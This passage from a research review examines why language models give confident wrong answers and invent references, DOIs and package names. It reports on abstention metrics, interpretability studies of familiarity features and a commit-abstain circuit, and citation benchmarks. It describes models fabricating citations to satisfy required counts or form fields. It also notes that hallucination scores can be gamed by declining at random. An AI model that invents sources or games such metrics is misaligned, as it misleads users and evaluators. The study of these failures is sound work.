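Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers had a certainty above the threshold, even though the model had shown that it knew the right answer. Tuning a model to follow instructions raised its certainty in its errors. About 20% of the basic Mistral model's errors had a certainty of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a certainty of at least 0.9. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma was at least as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter one.

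Measurement noise alone can't explain these cases, because the same questions tended to produce confident errors under both introductions. Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors that a model made under each one. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the two sets overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for randomly chosen sets of errors.

High certainty doesn't guarantee a correct answer, even when the model can produce the right one under other conditions. This finding applies to invented references too, but the exact percentages don't, because the researchers chose prompts that would induce errors and left out every question that a model couldn't reliably answer. A request for an obscure paper is often the kind of question they left out.

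Later work found the same problem in other settings. *HACK* (2025) reports high certainty in 9% to 43% of the errors that models made despite having the relevant knowledge. This range covers several models, prompts and measures. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined 5,537 predictions from Mistral-7B and 6,965 from Qwen-8B, all with a confidence of at least 0.95. At that level, confidence alone couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones, because instruction tuning had pushed the models' confidence in both close to certainty.

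*Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* (2026) is closer to the case of obscure references, because it includes facts that the models don't know. The researchers trained six models to decline when their own confidence was low. The models still answered 39% of all questions wrongly, and in nearly all of those cases (36% of all questions) they were too confident for the method to flag the error. Errors were two to three times as common for the least popular quarter of subjects as for the most popular. Narrow, rarely cited papers resemble those unpopular subjects.

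Declining to answer also changes the mix of errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) argues that when models express uncertainty more often, the remaining errors are mostly confident ones, which measures of uncertainty are least likely to detect. A second filter on the same confidence signal is unlikely to help much, because it would have to catch the errors that the first filter missed.

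### How a single score can reward silence

Benchmarks often report only a model's all-response rate and call it the hallucination rate. This counts a declined request as a correct answer. A model that fabricates 40% of its references could lower its rate to 4% by declining nine in ten requests at random. Its rate would then be lower than Opus 4.8's 10.2%, without the model getting any better at finding papers or spotting its own mistakes.

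Plain accuracy has the opposite bias, because it treats declining as an error. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the conflict with two imaginary models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 5% | 80% |
| Correct among answers | 99% | 90% |
| Wrong among all questions | 0.05% | 8% |
| Correct among all questions | 4.95% | 72% |

Model A has the better hallucination rate, and Model B has the better accuracy. Neither score shows which model is better at choosing when to answer, since Model B might also be right 99% of the time if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers. Subtracting the hallucination rate from accuracy doesn't solve the problem, because it just gives declining a score halfway between those for a correct answer and an error.

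*KGHaluBench* (2026) tests what models know about people, places and other entities. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave descriptions that matched the subject 38.80% of the time, but Llama's hallucination rate was 30.00% and Gemma's was 58.67%. Llama declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma less than 3%. If the two models know equally much, Llama avoided many errors by declining, without losing any correct answers. But the scores could also mean that Llama knows more than Gemma and declined some questions it could have answered.

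Scores that penalise wrong answers are harder to improve by declining at random, but they don't show why a model did badly. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, models from the OLMo 3 and Tulu 3 families scored worse than a system that declines every question. The OLMo 3 models declined 48% to 70% of the questions, and the Tulu 3 models declined 5% to 6%. When made to answer every question, the models got 35% to 61% right. A bad score could therefore come from gaps in the models' knowledge, poor decisions about when to decline, or both.

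A fairer comparison matches coverage, so that both systems answer the same share of requests. If a system has an adjustable threshold, researchers can easily vary it and plot the error rate at each level of coverage. A chatbot that decides for itself when to decline usually provides only one point on that plot. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared the error rate of a model trained to abstain with that of a system whose threshold they had adjusted until its coverage matched. Much of the trained model's apparent advantage came from better answers rather than from better decisions about when to decline.

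## How a model comes to answer or decline

A model can decline at the right times only if its internal activity differs between questions it can answer from memory and those it can't. Researchers have found several such differences by recording a model's activity as it processes a question, then altering that activity to see whether the response changes. The best studied is a signal that responds to whether a name is familiar. Familiarity is a fair guide to whether the model can recall the answer, but a name can be familiar even when the model has learned very little about it.

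A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model uses this list to compute the probabilities of the next token. A feature is a pattern in the model's activity that tends to appear with one recognisable thing, such as basketball or a particular person's name. To find features, researchers train a second network to rebuild the model's activity from a few patterns at a time, drawn from a very large set.

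### A default of declining

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the decision to answer or decline in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built a partial copy of the model out of 30 million features and used it to map how features raised or lowered one another on a given prompt. Then they tested the map by turning features up or down in the original model.

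One of their prompts asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name the model did not recognise. When they gave the model the start of a sentence about Batkin, without the chat format, it guessed pickleball. In the chat format it apologised and wrote that it could find no definitive record of him. Their map of the second case, together with a matching one for the basketball player Michael Jordan, suggests these steps:

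1. Features that are active in almost any conversation with the assistant switch on a group that Lindsey and colleagues label "can't answer". The model therefore starts out inclined to decline.
2. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen that group. They too seem to switch on by default whenever a name appears.
3. If the name is familiar, features for known people and known answers suppress both groups.
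4. With the "can't answer" features suppressed, features for the topic (here, sports) determine what the model writes.

The interventions mostly fitted this account. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a more or less random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened the same features on the Jordan question, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

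One result did not fit this account, because turning up the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question was not enough to make the model decline. The researchers also had to push features well beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successes. The study is good evidence that this mechanism exists in one model, but it does not show how often the mechanism determines whether the model answers or declines.

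### A famous researcher and a less famous one

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model to name one paper by a given researcher, a task close to supplying a reference. For Andrej Karpathy, a well-known figure in deep learning, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a real and famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. For Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, the model replied that it could not confidently name a paper.

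The model's internal activity on the two questions differed as the account predicts. On the Batson question, none of the "known answer" features from the earlier prompts was active. On the Karpathy question, several were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they partly suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers turned the "known answer" features down far enough, the model declined to name a paper by Karpathy as well.

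Recognising the name was apparently enough to make the model answer, although it had no reliable paper to offer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language summary of the work, calls this a misfire, in which recognising a name overrides the model's default of declining and the model makes a plausible guess. A researcher's name may appear on thousands of web pages, but far fewer pair it with a particular title, so a model may well learn to recognise the name long before it can recall the paper.

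The example is limited because the model attributed a real paper to the wrong author rather than inventing a paper. The answer also does not prove that the model had learned none of Karpathy's papers, since it may have learned some and still given a more famous title in the same field.

### Familiarity features in open models

Similar features have been found in other developers' models, which makes the finding less likely to be specific to Claude. A few months before Anthropic's study, *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported them in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2 and reproduced the result in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

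They began by sorting basketball players, films, cities and songs according to what the model could recall about them. An item counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the cases in between. For each feature they then computed a separation score:

s = (share of unknown items on which the feature is active) − (share of known items on which it is active)

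A feature that is active on 80% of unknown items and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. Ferrando and colleagues ranked features by their lowest score across the four kinds of item and kept the highest-ranked, so a feature that worked only for films would not qualify. They chose features that mark known items the same way, with the score reversed. The best features were in the middle layers.

These features respond to more than rare words. The "known" feature was active on *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and the "unknown" feature on "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The extra letter in "Michael Joordan" was enough to activate the "unknown" feature. It was also active more often on titles of songs released after the models' training data ended.

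To test whether the features affect declining, the researchers asked the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model 100 questions about unknown items. Adding the "unknown" feature to the model's activity made it decline almost every time. Adding the "known" feature made it decline only slightly less often. The added signal was about twice the size of all the model's other activity at that point, so this test alone is weak evidence of what the feature does at its natural strength. In a better test, the researchers edited the model's weights so that no part of it could produce the "unknown" feature, and the model then declined far less often.

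Both groups found that familiarity influences whether a model declines to answer, but the features that mattered most differed between models. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, boosting the "known" features changed the response, while boosting the "unknown" features was not enough to change it. In Gemma 2 2B, the "unknown" feature had a much larger effect than the "known" one. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B than in Gemma 2 2B, which is a reason for caution in applying these findings to far larger commercial models.

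Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base version of Gemma, before its training as an assistant, and they also affected how often the chat version declined to answer. This suggests that a model learns to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones just by predicting text, and later training connects that distinction to declining.

The features also affect recall. To answer a question about a person, a model has to use components called attention heads to copy facts from the tokens of the person's name to the place where it writes the answer. Several heads in Gemma 2 put less weight on unfamiliar names, and adding the "unknown" feature reduced the weight even for familiar ones. A weak familiarity signal may therefore make a model worse at finding a fact as well as more likely to decline.

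Besides familiarity, a model's internal activity can carry some information about whether its answer will be wrong, even when the model goes on to answer. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the activity just before a model answered, excluding questions it declined. In the chat version of Gemma 2B, a model from the previous generation, one feature tended to be more active before wrong answers than before right ones. When a wrong answer and a right one were picked at random, the feature was more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The same feature responds to ordinary text about undisclosed facts, such as a news report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation.

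### The margin between answering and declining

Why a model might answer despite such a warning is the subject of Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, a preprint from September 2026. They measured a model's leaning at the moment when it has read the question but written nothing. At that point the model has a score, called a logit, for every token that could come first. Nguyen and colleagues listed 17 tokens that usually open a reply declining to answer, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and "Cannot", and treated all other tokens as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is

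Δ(x) = z_c − z_a

where *z_c* is the highest score among the answering tokens and *z_a* the highest among the declining tokens. The model leans towards answering if the margin is zero or more, and towards declining if it is negative. Because a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, the margin is also a ratio of probabilities. On one unanswerable question, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25. Its favourite answering token was therefore about 26 times as likely as its favourite declining token (e^3.25 ≈ 26).

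The researchers applied the measure to ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They sampled 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, which contain unanswerable questions of different kinds:

- KUQ has questions to which nobody knows the answer, such as unsolved problems and future events.
- SQuAD 2.0 pairs a question with a passage that seems relevant but does not contain the answer.
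- MuSiQue has questions that require several documents, one of which is missing.

The sign of the margin correctly predicted whether the model would answer or decline in 97.6% of cases. Most of the exceptions were replies that began like an answer but then declined. In these models, the choice between answering and declining is therefore nearly always visible before the model writes its first word, and so before it produces any part of an identifier.

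The margin also helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. In a random pair with one of each, the answerable question had the higher margin about 81% of the time on average. But 27% of the unanswerable questions still had a margin of zero or more, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. For those questions, the signal was too weak to change the outcome.

### Early commitment and late correction

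The residual stream is a sum, so the margin is too. Nguyen and colleagues could therefore split the margin into contributions from each attention head and each MLP (the model's other main type of processing block), plus a small remainder. Positive contributions push the model towards answering and negative ones towards declining.

To find the parts that matter, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable gate to each one, from 0 (shut) to 1 (open), and tuned all the gates together so that the margin rose on answerable questions and fell on unanswerable ones. They then repeated the tuning with a pressure pushing every gate shut, and again with a pressure pushing every gate open. They classed the parts whose gates stayed open despite the first pressure as commitment components, and those whose gates stayed shut despite the second as abstention components. The remaining gates followed the pressure.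 The commitment and abstention components together made up about 5% of the parts in a typical model, and Nguyen and colleagues call them the commit-abstain circuit.

The commitment components tend to sit in earlier layers. Between 60% and 70% of the way through the layers, every model had passed more than twice as many commitment components as abstention components, and the numbers evened out only near the end. The running total rose towards answering through the first 80% of the layers, even on unanswerable questions that the model went on to decline, where it then fell sharply. On unanswerable questions that the model answered, the total kept rising for longer and fell too late. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as commitment that builds early and a correction that is often too weak to reverse it.

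Their own interventions complicate the description. They amplified each group of components by a factor of up to three, with these average results:

| Change to the model | Unanswerable questions answered | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Commitment components amplified | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Abstention components amplified | 19.7% | 41.5% |

At this strength, the commitment and abstention components have about equally strong effects. The commitment components were clearly stronger only when amplified by a factor of ten or more, a level at which their signal overwhelms all others in the model. Amplifying the abstention components did not make the model better at choosing which questions to answer, since its answer rate fell by about ten percentage points on both unanswerable and answerable questions. Pan and colleagues found much the same when they used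 prompts to make models more cautious.

Removing the commitment components changed 31.7% of decisions from declining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, although it should have made the models decline more. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the components holding much of the information that separates answerable questions from unanswerable ones, so that removing them blurs the distinction. "Commitment component" is a loose name, because the gating procedure picks out parts that favour answering *more* on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, rather than parts that always favour answering.

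### What a better reading of the signal gained

Some information in the individual contributions is lost when the model adds them up. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to decide from the contributions of the circuit's components whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin, a gain of 12.2 points. The same kind of network gained almost nothing when given an equal number of randomly chosen components. On two datasets not used in training, the original network's gain averaged 6.9 points.

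Most of the improvement came from the models declining fewer answerable questions. The share they declined fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. The test sets seem to have had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. If so, the share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell by only about 5 points.

Extending these results to references requires an inference, because Nguyen and colleagues tested questions that have no answer, or none in the supplied text, and excluded wrong answers to answerable questions from their account. A request for a real paper's DOI is answerable, but the model may not have stored the DOI. The decision to answer or decline could well work in a similar way, since in both cases the model has to turn an internal warning into a first token that begins a refusal. But a network trained on their labels would learn to answer a DOI request whether or not the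 model could recall the digits. Labels for references would need to record which answers each model has stored.

### Rare papers and invented ones

If familiarity tips a model into answering, fabrication should be most common for things that are slightly familiar. A model should usually decline when the name means nothing to it and usually be right when the thing is famous. Invented numbers show the shape of the prediction:

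| Paper asked about | How often the model answers | Right when it answers | Wrong among all requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not exist | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Real but rarely cited | 70% | 10% | 63% |
| Famous | 98% | 95% | 5% |

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this prediction on commercial models. Its main benchmark, from February 2026, measures something broader, using 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and each question comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks them for packages and functions that don't exist.

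In the other three subjects, the judging system extracts claims with their citations, searches the web, and reads the cited source in full where it can. A claim counts as a hallucination if the reference fails the check or the source doesn't support the claim. On a sample of more than 120 claims, the system agreed with human reviewers 97.0% of the time about references and 87.9% of the time about content. To limit costs, Fan and colleagues ran 100 of the 250 opening questions in each of these subjects and checked up to five claims per reply. They left statements of uncertainty out of the count, so the result is closer to an answered-only rate than an all-response rate.

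Without web search, the average hallucination rate ranged from 53.8% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning on to 85.1% for GPT-5-nano. With search, the best model's rate was still about 30%. Many of these failures concern what a source says. On the research questions, 38.6% of Claude Opus 4.5's claims failed the reference check and 83.9% failed the content check.

These rates cover every kind of error, so Fan and colleagues ran a separate test to compare invented items with rare ones. It had 350 short questions, 50 in each of seven groups. One group was about research papers whose titles the researchers had made up, and another was about real papers with fewer than 50 citations. Two more groups made the same comparison for works of art. The questions were worded the same way for invented and rare items. For example, the researchers asked who wrote "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials",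 which doesn't exist, and asked for the DOI of a real paper, with six citations, about people who donated plasma after having COVID-19.

Models declined more often when the item was invented and gave more wrong answers when it was rare but real, even though only answers about real papers could be scored as correct. Fan and colleagues hypothesise that an invented title leaves no consistent trace in the training text, whereas a rare paper leaves enough for a guess to have some chance of success, but they did not look inside the models. With 50 questions per group, each rate could be off by up to about 14 points, so only the large gaps mean much. The models may also have recognised the invented titles by some other clue.

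The test left out famous papers, but Linardon's experiment with GPT-4o and *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* both found fewer errors on better-known subjects. Those studies used different models and tasks, so nobody has yet shown the full rise and fall in a single experiment. Even so, the pattern means that a benchmark with questions only about papers that don't exist, like the one in *MuninAI*, will probably make a model look more careful than it is with the obscure but real papers that authors need to cite.

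### What familiarity leaves unexplained

Name recognition can't explain some of the behaviour in these studies. KUQ's unsolved problems and future events often involve well-known people and subjects, yet the models in the commit-abstain study leaned towards declining on most of the unanswerable questions they saw. Familiarity also can't explain the errors that Simhi and colleagues collected on questions that a model otherwise answered reliably.

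The 26-model test poses a different difficulty, because its passages usually gave the model no author or title to recognise. Lindsey and colleagues think familiar topics suppress the default of declining, as familiar names do. A passage about a common disease would be a familiar topic, which would explain why models so rarely declined, but the researchers' experiments on this point used people's names.

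The low rates of declining in that test also seem to conflict with the idea that models decline by default. Nguyen and colleagues describe nearly the reverse of Anthropic's account. They find that a lean towards answering builds first and a correction comes later. The two accounts may be compatible, since Anthropic's describes which features suppress which and Nguyen's describes the order of events across layers. Alternatively, they may differ because developers trained their models differently. The high rates of declining for Claude Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5 would fit a stronger default to decline in Anthropic's models, but other Claude models rarely declined.

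A reasoning model writes a long draft before it replies, so its first token no longer distinguishes answering from declining. In the short questions from Fan and colleagues, GPT-5.2 declined much more often with reasoning switched on, especially about rare items, while DeepSeek's models tended to decline less often. Models also declined much more often on these short questions than in the main benchmark's long, open-ended conversations. A model that declines to give the DOI of an obscure paper when asked directly may still supply one in the middle of a long answer.

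## Why invented identifiers appear inside answers the model chose to give

Nguyen and colleagues found that a model usually settles whether to answer before it writes its first word. That choice covers the whole reply, but the reply may contain ten references, each with a title, several authors, a journal, a year and a number or two. The model may recall only some of these details, and unless it leaves out the rest, it will guess them.

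### One answer with many chances of error

Suppose that every reference in a list has the same chance *p* of being invented, and that the list has *n* references. The chance that the list contains at least one invention is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 5% and the list has ten references, this comes to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The same formula gives these figures for other lists:

| Chance that each reference is invented | 5 references | 10 references | 30 references |
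|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 26% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 41% | 65% | 96% |

Models working without web search often do worse than this. Naser measured rates from 11.4% to 56.8%, and even at 11.4%, about 70% of ten-reference lists would contain at least one invented reference.

The formula assumes that one invented reference doesn't make others in the same list more likely. In practice, a list on an obscure subject will probably contain several. If 5% of references are invented on average, the share of ten-reference lists with at least one invented reference could range from 5%, if every affected list is entirely invented, to 50%, if no list contains more than one.

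One experiment allows a rough check of the assumption. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) had Claude Sonnet write 144 short paragraphs with five citations each, and their software confirmed that 38.1% of the citations existed. The median paragraph had two confirmed citations, and the middle half had between one and three. The median and range would be the same if each citation independently had a 38.1% chance of being confirmed, but five citations per paragraph are too few to reveal mild clustering.

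A model can avoid such errors by declining the whole request, but if it invents 5% of its references, a user who asked for ten usually loses nine or ten real ones to avoid at most one invention. A model that answers, though, would have to get each reference right about 99% of the time for 90% of its ten-reference lists to be free of inventions.

### Knowing the item but not its identifier

The parts of a reference also differ in how easily a model can supply them. A software package, for example, can have one name inside a program and another in the registry. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, cite a popular image-processing library that is loaded in Python as "cv2" but installed as "opencv-python". A model could write correct code with the library and still get the installation command wrong.

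A model can fabricate part of a date when the required format is more specific than the information it has. Boudourides (2026), in *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gave OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini the title, authors and year of 50 publications on COVID-19 and asked for further details, including the full publication date. The model had no search tool. About 48 of its 50 dates had the right year, which the prompt had supplied, but only about 5 were entirely right. The model usually wrote 1 January. The prompt specified a year, month and day, so the model could not give the year alone in an accepted format.

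In a second part of the experiment, the model was asked for the birth dates of nineteenth-century philosophers. It gave 22 April 1824 for Kuno Fischer, who was born on 23 July 1824. The year alone would have been more useful to a reader. A DOI can't be usefully shortened in this way because its opening digits identify only the organisation that registered it, so the model can either give the complete string or leave it out.

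How strongly a form pushes a model to fill every space is the subject of Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*. The experiment put questions to thirteen models about material that could not contain the answer. One item was a social-media post with 12,400 likes and no visible replies, and the question was what people were saying in the replies. The models answered in one of three formats:

- a few sentences of prose;
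- a form in JSON, a structured format that other software can read, in which every field accepted "insufficient evidence" or an empty value;
- a JSON form with required fields and no such option.

GPT-5.5 invented an answer in one of 40 trials when it responded in prose, and in none when it filled in a form that let it decline to answer. When the form's fields were required, it invented an answer in all 40 trials. Nine open-weight models also did so in every trial with required fields. Telling GPT-5.5 not to infer people's feelings made no difference when the fields were required, although this part of the test used only ten trials per model.

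The type of field also mattered. In a second set of items, the form asked about a customer's phone call that nobody had transcribed. GPT-5.5 had to choose the customer's mood from a fixed list, and it made one up in all 20 trials. The form also required a quotation from the customer, but that field accepted any text, and in all 20 trials the model wrote that no quotation was available.

A DOI field normally accepts any text, including "unknown", so it resembles the quotation field more than the mood field. Software would force the model to invent a DOI only if it rejected everything that did not look like one. The 100% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often a required DOI field leads to a false DOI. But it does show that a model that is honest in conversation may not be honest when filling in the forms that many programs use.

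Some models explained in prose why they couldn't complete the required form instead of inventing entries for it. On the social-media posts, Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in all 40 trials and Claude Opus 4.8 in 39 of 53. This is the honest response, but a program expecting a completed form would treat it as a failure, which gives developers a reason to discourage it.

### Blanks in some places and guesses in others

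Models sometimes abstain partially, giving a reference without its DOI, but they also fill in fields they should have left empty.

In Boudourides' test on 50 COVID-19 publications, gpt-4.1-mini left the DOI empty for 38 and supplied an incorrect one for the other 12. Eight were fabricated DOIs that did not resolve, and four were mismatched DOIs that led to other publications.

The model supplied 12 DOIs, all wrong, and left the other 38 blank, so the all-response rate for DOIs was 24% and the answered-only rate was 100%. If the model had left blanks where it was least sure, the 12 it supplied should have been its best. Its true success rate on the DOIs it chose to give was probably no higher than about 22%. Nobody asked it to fill in the other 38, so the results don't show how many errors the blanks prevented. The prompt required a DOI field and didn't mention leaving it empty, so the model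 left those blanks without being told it could.

The prompt about philosophers told the model to give an empty string for anything unknown. The model still supplied birth dates for 1,085 of 1,527 philosophers, and 73% of those dates matched neither Wikidata nor DBpedia, two public databases. For birthplaces, the figure was 80%. The matching rule counted a date with only the right year as a mismatch, so the model's answers were more accurate than these percentages imply. Even so, the option to leave a blank did not stop the model from completing dates that it could get only partly right.

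Larger models with web search also differ in what they leave out. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, April 2026) examined this in BibTeX entries. BibTeX is a plain-text format that gives each detail of a reference its own labelled field. A writer can omit a field, so a model can easily leave out a DOI it doesn't have.

The researchers chose 931 papers in artificial intelligence, medicine, materials science and quantum computing. Of these, 393 were highly cited, 347 were rarely cited, and 191 were so recent that the models had probably not seen them in training. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each received one request per paper, with the title and one or two authors' names, and could search the web. The researchers then gave every field in the resulting 2,793 entries one of these labels:

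- *correct*, if it matched any published version of the paper;
- *missing*, if the true record had a value and the entry did not;
- *partially correct*, such as a shortened list of authors;
- *substituted*, if the value came from a different paper or version;
- *fabricated*, if it had no identifiable source;
- *not applicable*, such as a volume number for a preprint.

Fixed rules settled 93.6% of the applicable fields. A small Google model judged the rest, and a human reviewer agreed with it on about 80% of a sample.

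Overall, 83.6% of the fields were correct, 10.1% were missing and 1.8% were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the most fields missing, at 13.8%, while the study's totals imply about 11% for GPT-5. GPT-5 fabricated the most, at 2.2%, but this was only slightly more than the 1.9% or so that the totals imply for Claude. Counting every kind of wrong value, about 5.8% of Claude's fields and 8.0% of GPT-5's contained an error, while the two models got almost the same share right. These results are consistent with Claude leaving some fields blank where GPT-5 guessed.

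A missing field is only weak evidence that the model abstained. The model may have copied a web page that didn't list the DOI, or it may habitually write short entries. Every field also counts as missing in the 23 replies that contained no usable entry, 22 of which came from Gemini.

DOIs were among the least accurate fields. About 75.5% were correct and 16.0% missing, which leaves 8.5% wrong, or roughly one in ten of those the models supplied. Some of these were less harmful than an invention, because the judging model often marked a preprint's DOI as belonging to another work. Accuracy fell sharply for papers that the models were unlikely to have memorised:

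| Field | Highly cited papers | Rarely cited papers | Recent papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | 97.3% | 90.4% | 79.8% |
| Year | 98.7% | 88.3% | 67.0% |
| DOI | 90.0% | 73.0% | 52.2% |
| Pages | 93.2% | 74.9% | 41.4% |

The prompt supplied the first author's name, so only the other three rows reflect what the models recalled or found. Accuracy fell further for page numbers and DOIs than for the year. The models searched the web for more than 97% of the recent papers, so a failure to search can't explain the drop. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that a model often finds the right paper and then reconstructs its details from memory. They could not confirm this, because the companies' search tools don't show where each detail came from.

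Errors within an entry strongly tended to occur together. About half of the entries (50.9%) were entirely correct, whereas fewer than a quarter would have been if errors were independent. When the journal or conference was wrong or missing, the DOI was also wrong or missing in 98% of cases. Still, 65% of the flawed entries had only one or two faulty fields, and most of these entries would have been usable references if the model had left those fields blank.

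### Giving the model permission to leave a blank

If models guess because they assume they must answer, permission to leave a blank should help. Tests so far suggest that it helps some models a little and others a great deal. *Prompt-Induced Answer Abstention in LLMs*, a personal research project, asked nine open-weight models 247 obscure questions drawn from random Wikipedia pages, then asked them again with an instruction to leave the answer blank when uncertain. The models withdrew 17.4% of their wrong answers, nearly twice the 9.5% rate for right answers, but they still answered most of the questions they had gotten wrong.

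In Usman's test, GPT-5.5 took the "insufficient evidence" option every time and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 91% of trials. The nine open-weight models instead invented answers in 60% to 100% of trials, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 90%.

A further test makes it less likely that the smaller models overlooked the option or had trouble producing it. Usman restricted five open-weight models to valid entries for the form, including "insufficient evidence" or an empty value. In 203 usable trials, the models never chose the option in the three fields where it mattered most, which covered what the replies said. They chose it 12 times in a fourth field, on how controversial the post was, so they were able to produce the phrase.

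None of these experiments let models leave only the DOI or another identifier blank. Naboulsi's prompts, which let models say they weren't certain a source existed, reduced fabrication mainly because the models gave fewer citations. A more direct test would be to request the same references with and without permission to omit the DOI, then count the false DOIs avoided and the correct ones lost. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

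### Requests that leave little room to decline

Many prompts push the other way by fixing the number or kind of references the user wants. Zhao and colleagues tested several such prompts in March 2026, using 144 questions from six broad fields. Besides Claude Sonnet, they used GPT-4o and two smaller open-weight models. None had web search. The basic prompt asked for a paragraph with exactly five citations. The others added one of these constraints, or all three together:

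- a range of publication years;
- a survey of several approaches, with eight citations;
- an instruction not to claim access to memorised training documents.

The software looked up each citation in Crossref and Semantic Scholar, another scholarly index, and scored its resemblance to the closest record:

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

Here *t*, *a*, *y* and *v* measure agreement on the title, authors, year and venue, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of at least 0.85 meant that the citation existed. A score below 0.60 meant that it was fabricated, and anything between counted as unresolved. The share found to exist was as follows:

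| Prompt | Claude Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 38.1% | 23.5% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Range of years | 11.9% | 1.9% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Survey | 47.5% | 20.3% | 2.0% | 3.8% |
| No claim to memorised documents | 34.9% | 17.5% | 7.8% | 4.5% |
| All three | 10.6% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

Restricting the publication years hurt citation accuracy more than any other single constraint. The share of Claude Sonnet's citations that existed fell from 0.381 to 0.119, and the share that were fabricated rose from 0.157 to 0.347. The models still supplied about five citations, and at most 2.6% of these fell outside the requested years. They met the easy requirements, the number and the dates, with papers that often did not exist, when a shorter list would have been more useful.

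The fall reflects more than the effect of pressure. Every date range ended in 2025 and the typical one covered five years, so the restriction also steered the models towards recent papers, which they know least well. Even the basic prompt demanded exactly five citations, so a model that gave fewer would have broken its instructions in every condition. Asking for more did not always worsen results, since Claude Sonnet did better on the survey and its fabricated share barely changed.

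Between 36% and 61% of citations remained unresolved, depending on the model and prompt. The researchers checked 35 of these by hand and found that 16 were fabricated, 4 were real, and 15 were still uncertain. If the same proportions hold for Claude Sonnet, about 37% of its citations were fabricated with the basic prompt and about 59% with the range-of-years prompt.

The instruction about memorised documents led models to omit the DOI more often. The effect was largest for Llama, where the share of citations with a DOI fell by 11.4 percentage points. The share of citations that the software could confirm also fell slightly, partly because a DOI is the strongest clue for matching a citation to a record. Omitting the DOI avoids a false number but makes a real paper harder for software to find.

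Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in 36 academic-style documents written by Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written without such requirements more often made unsupported claims. Thirty-six documents are too few to estimate precise rates, but the trade-off is plausible. Dropping the demand for citations removes the opportunity to invent them, though the claims may be no more reliable.

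### Package names

Writing code pushes a model to name packages, because a program that depends on a library won't run without it. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each and checked the packages in their answers against the main registries for Python and JavaScript. A name counted as invented if no package of that name existed when the model wrote it. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the package names were invented.

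The results also show how declining can hide errors in the remaining answers. The first column below overstates abstention because it counts replies with no usable code as well as declined requests. The last column, calculated from the study's figures, excludes both and gives the share of remaining answers with at least one invented name.

| Model | Declined or no usable code | Invented, among package names | Invention, among all replies | Invention, among answers |
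|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 3.6% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.0% | 4.8% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.5% | 5.0% | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.8% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 4.8% | 3.4% | 3.7% |

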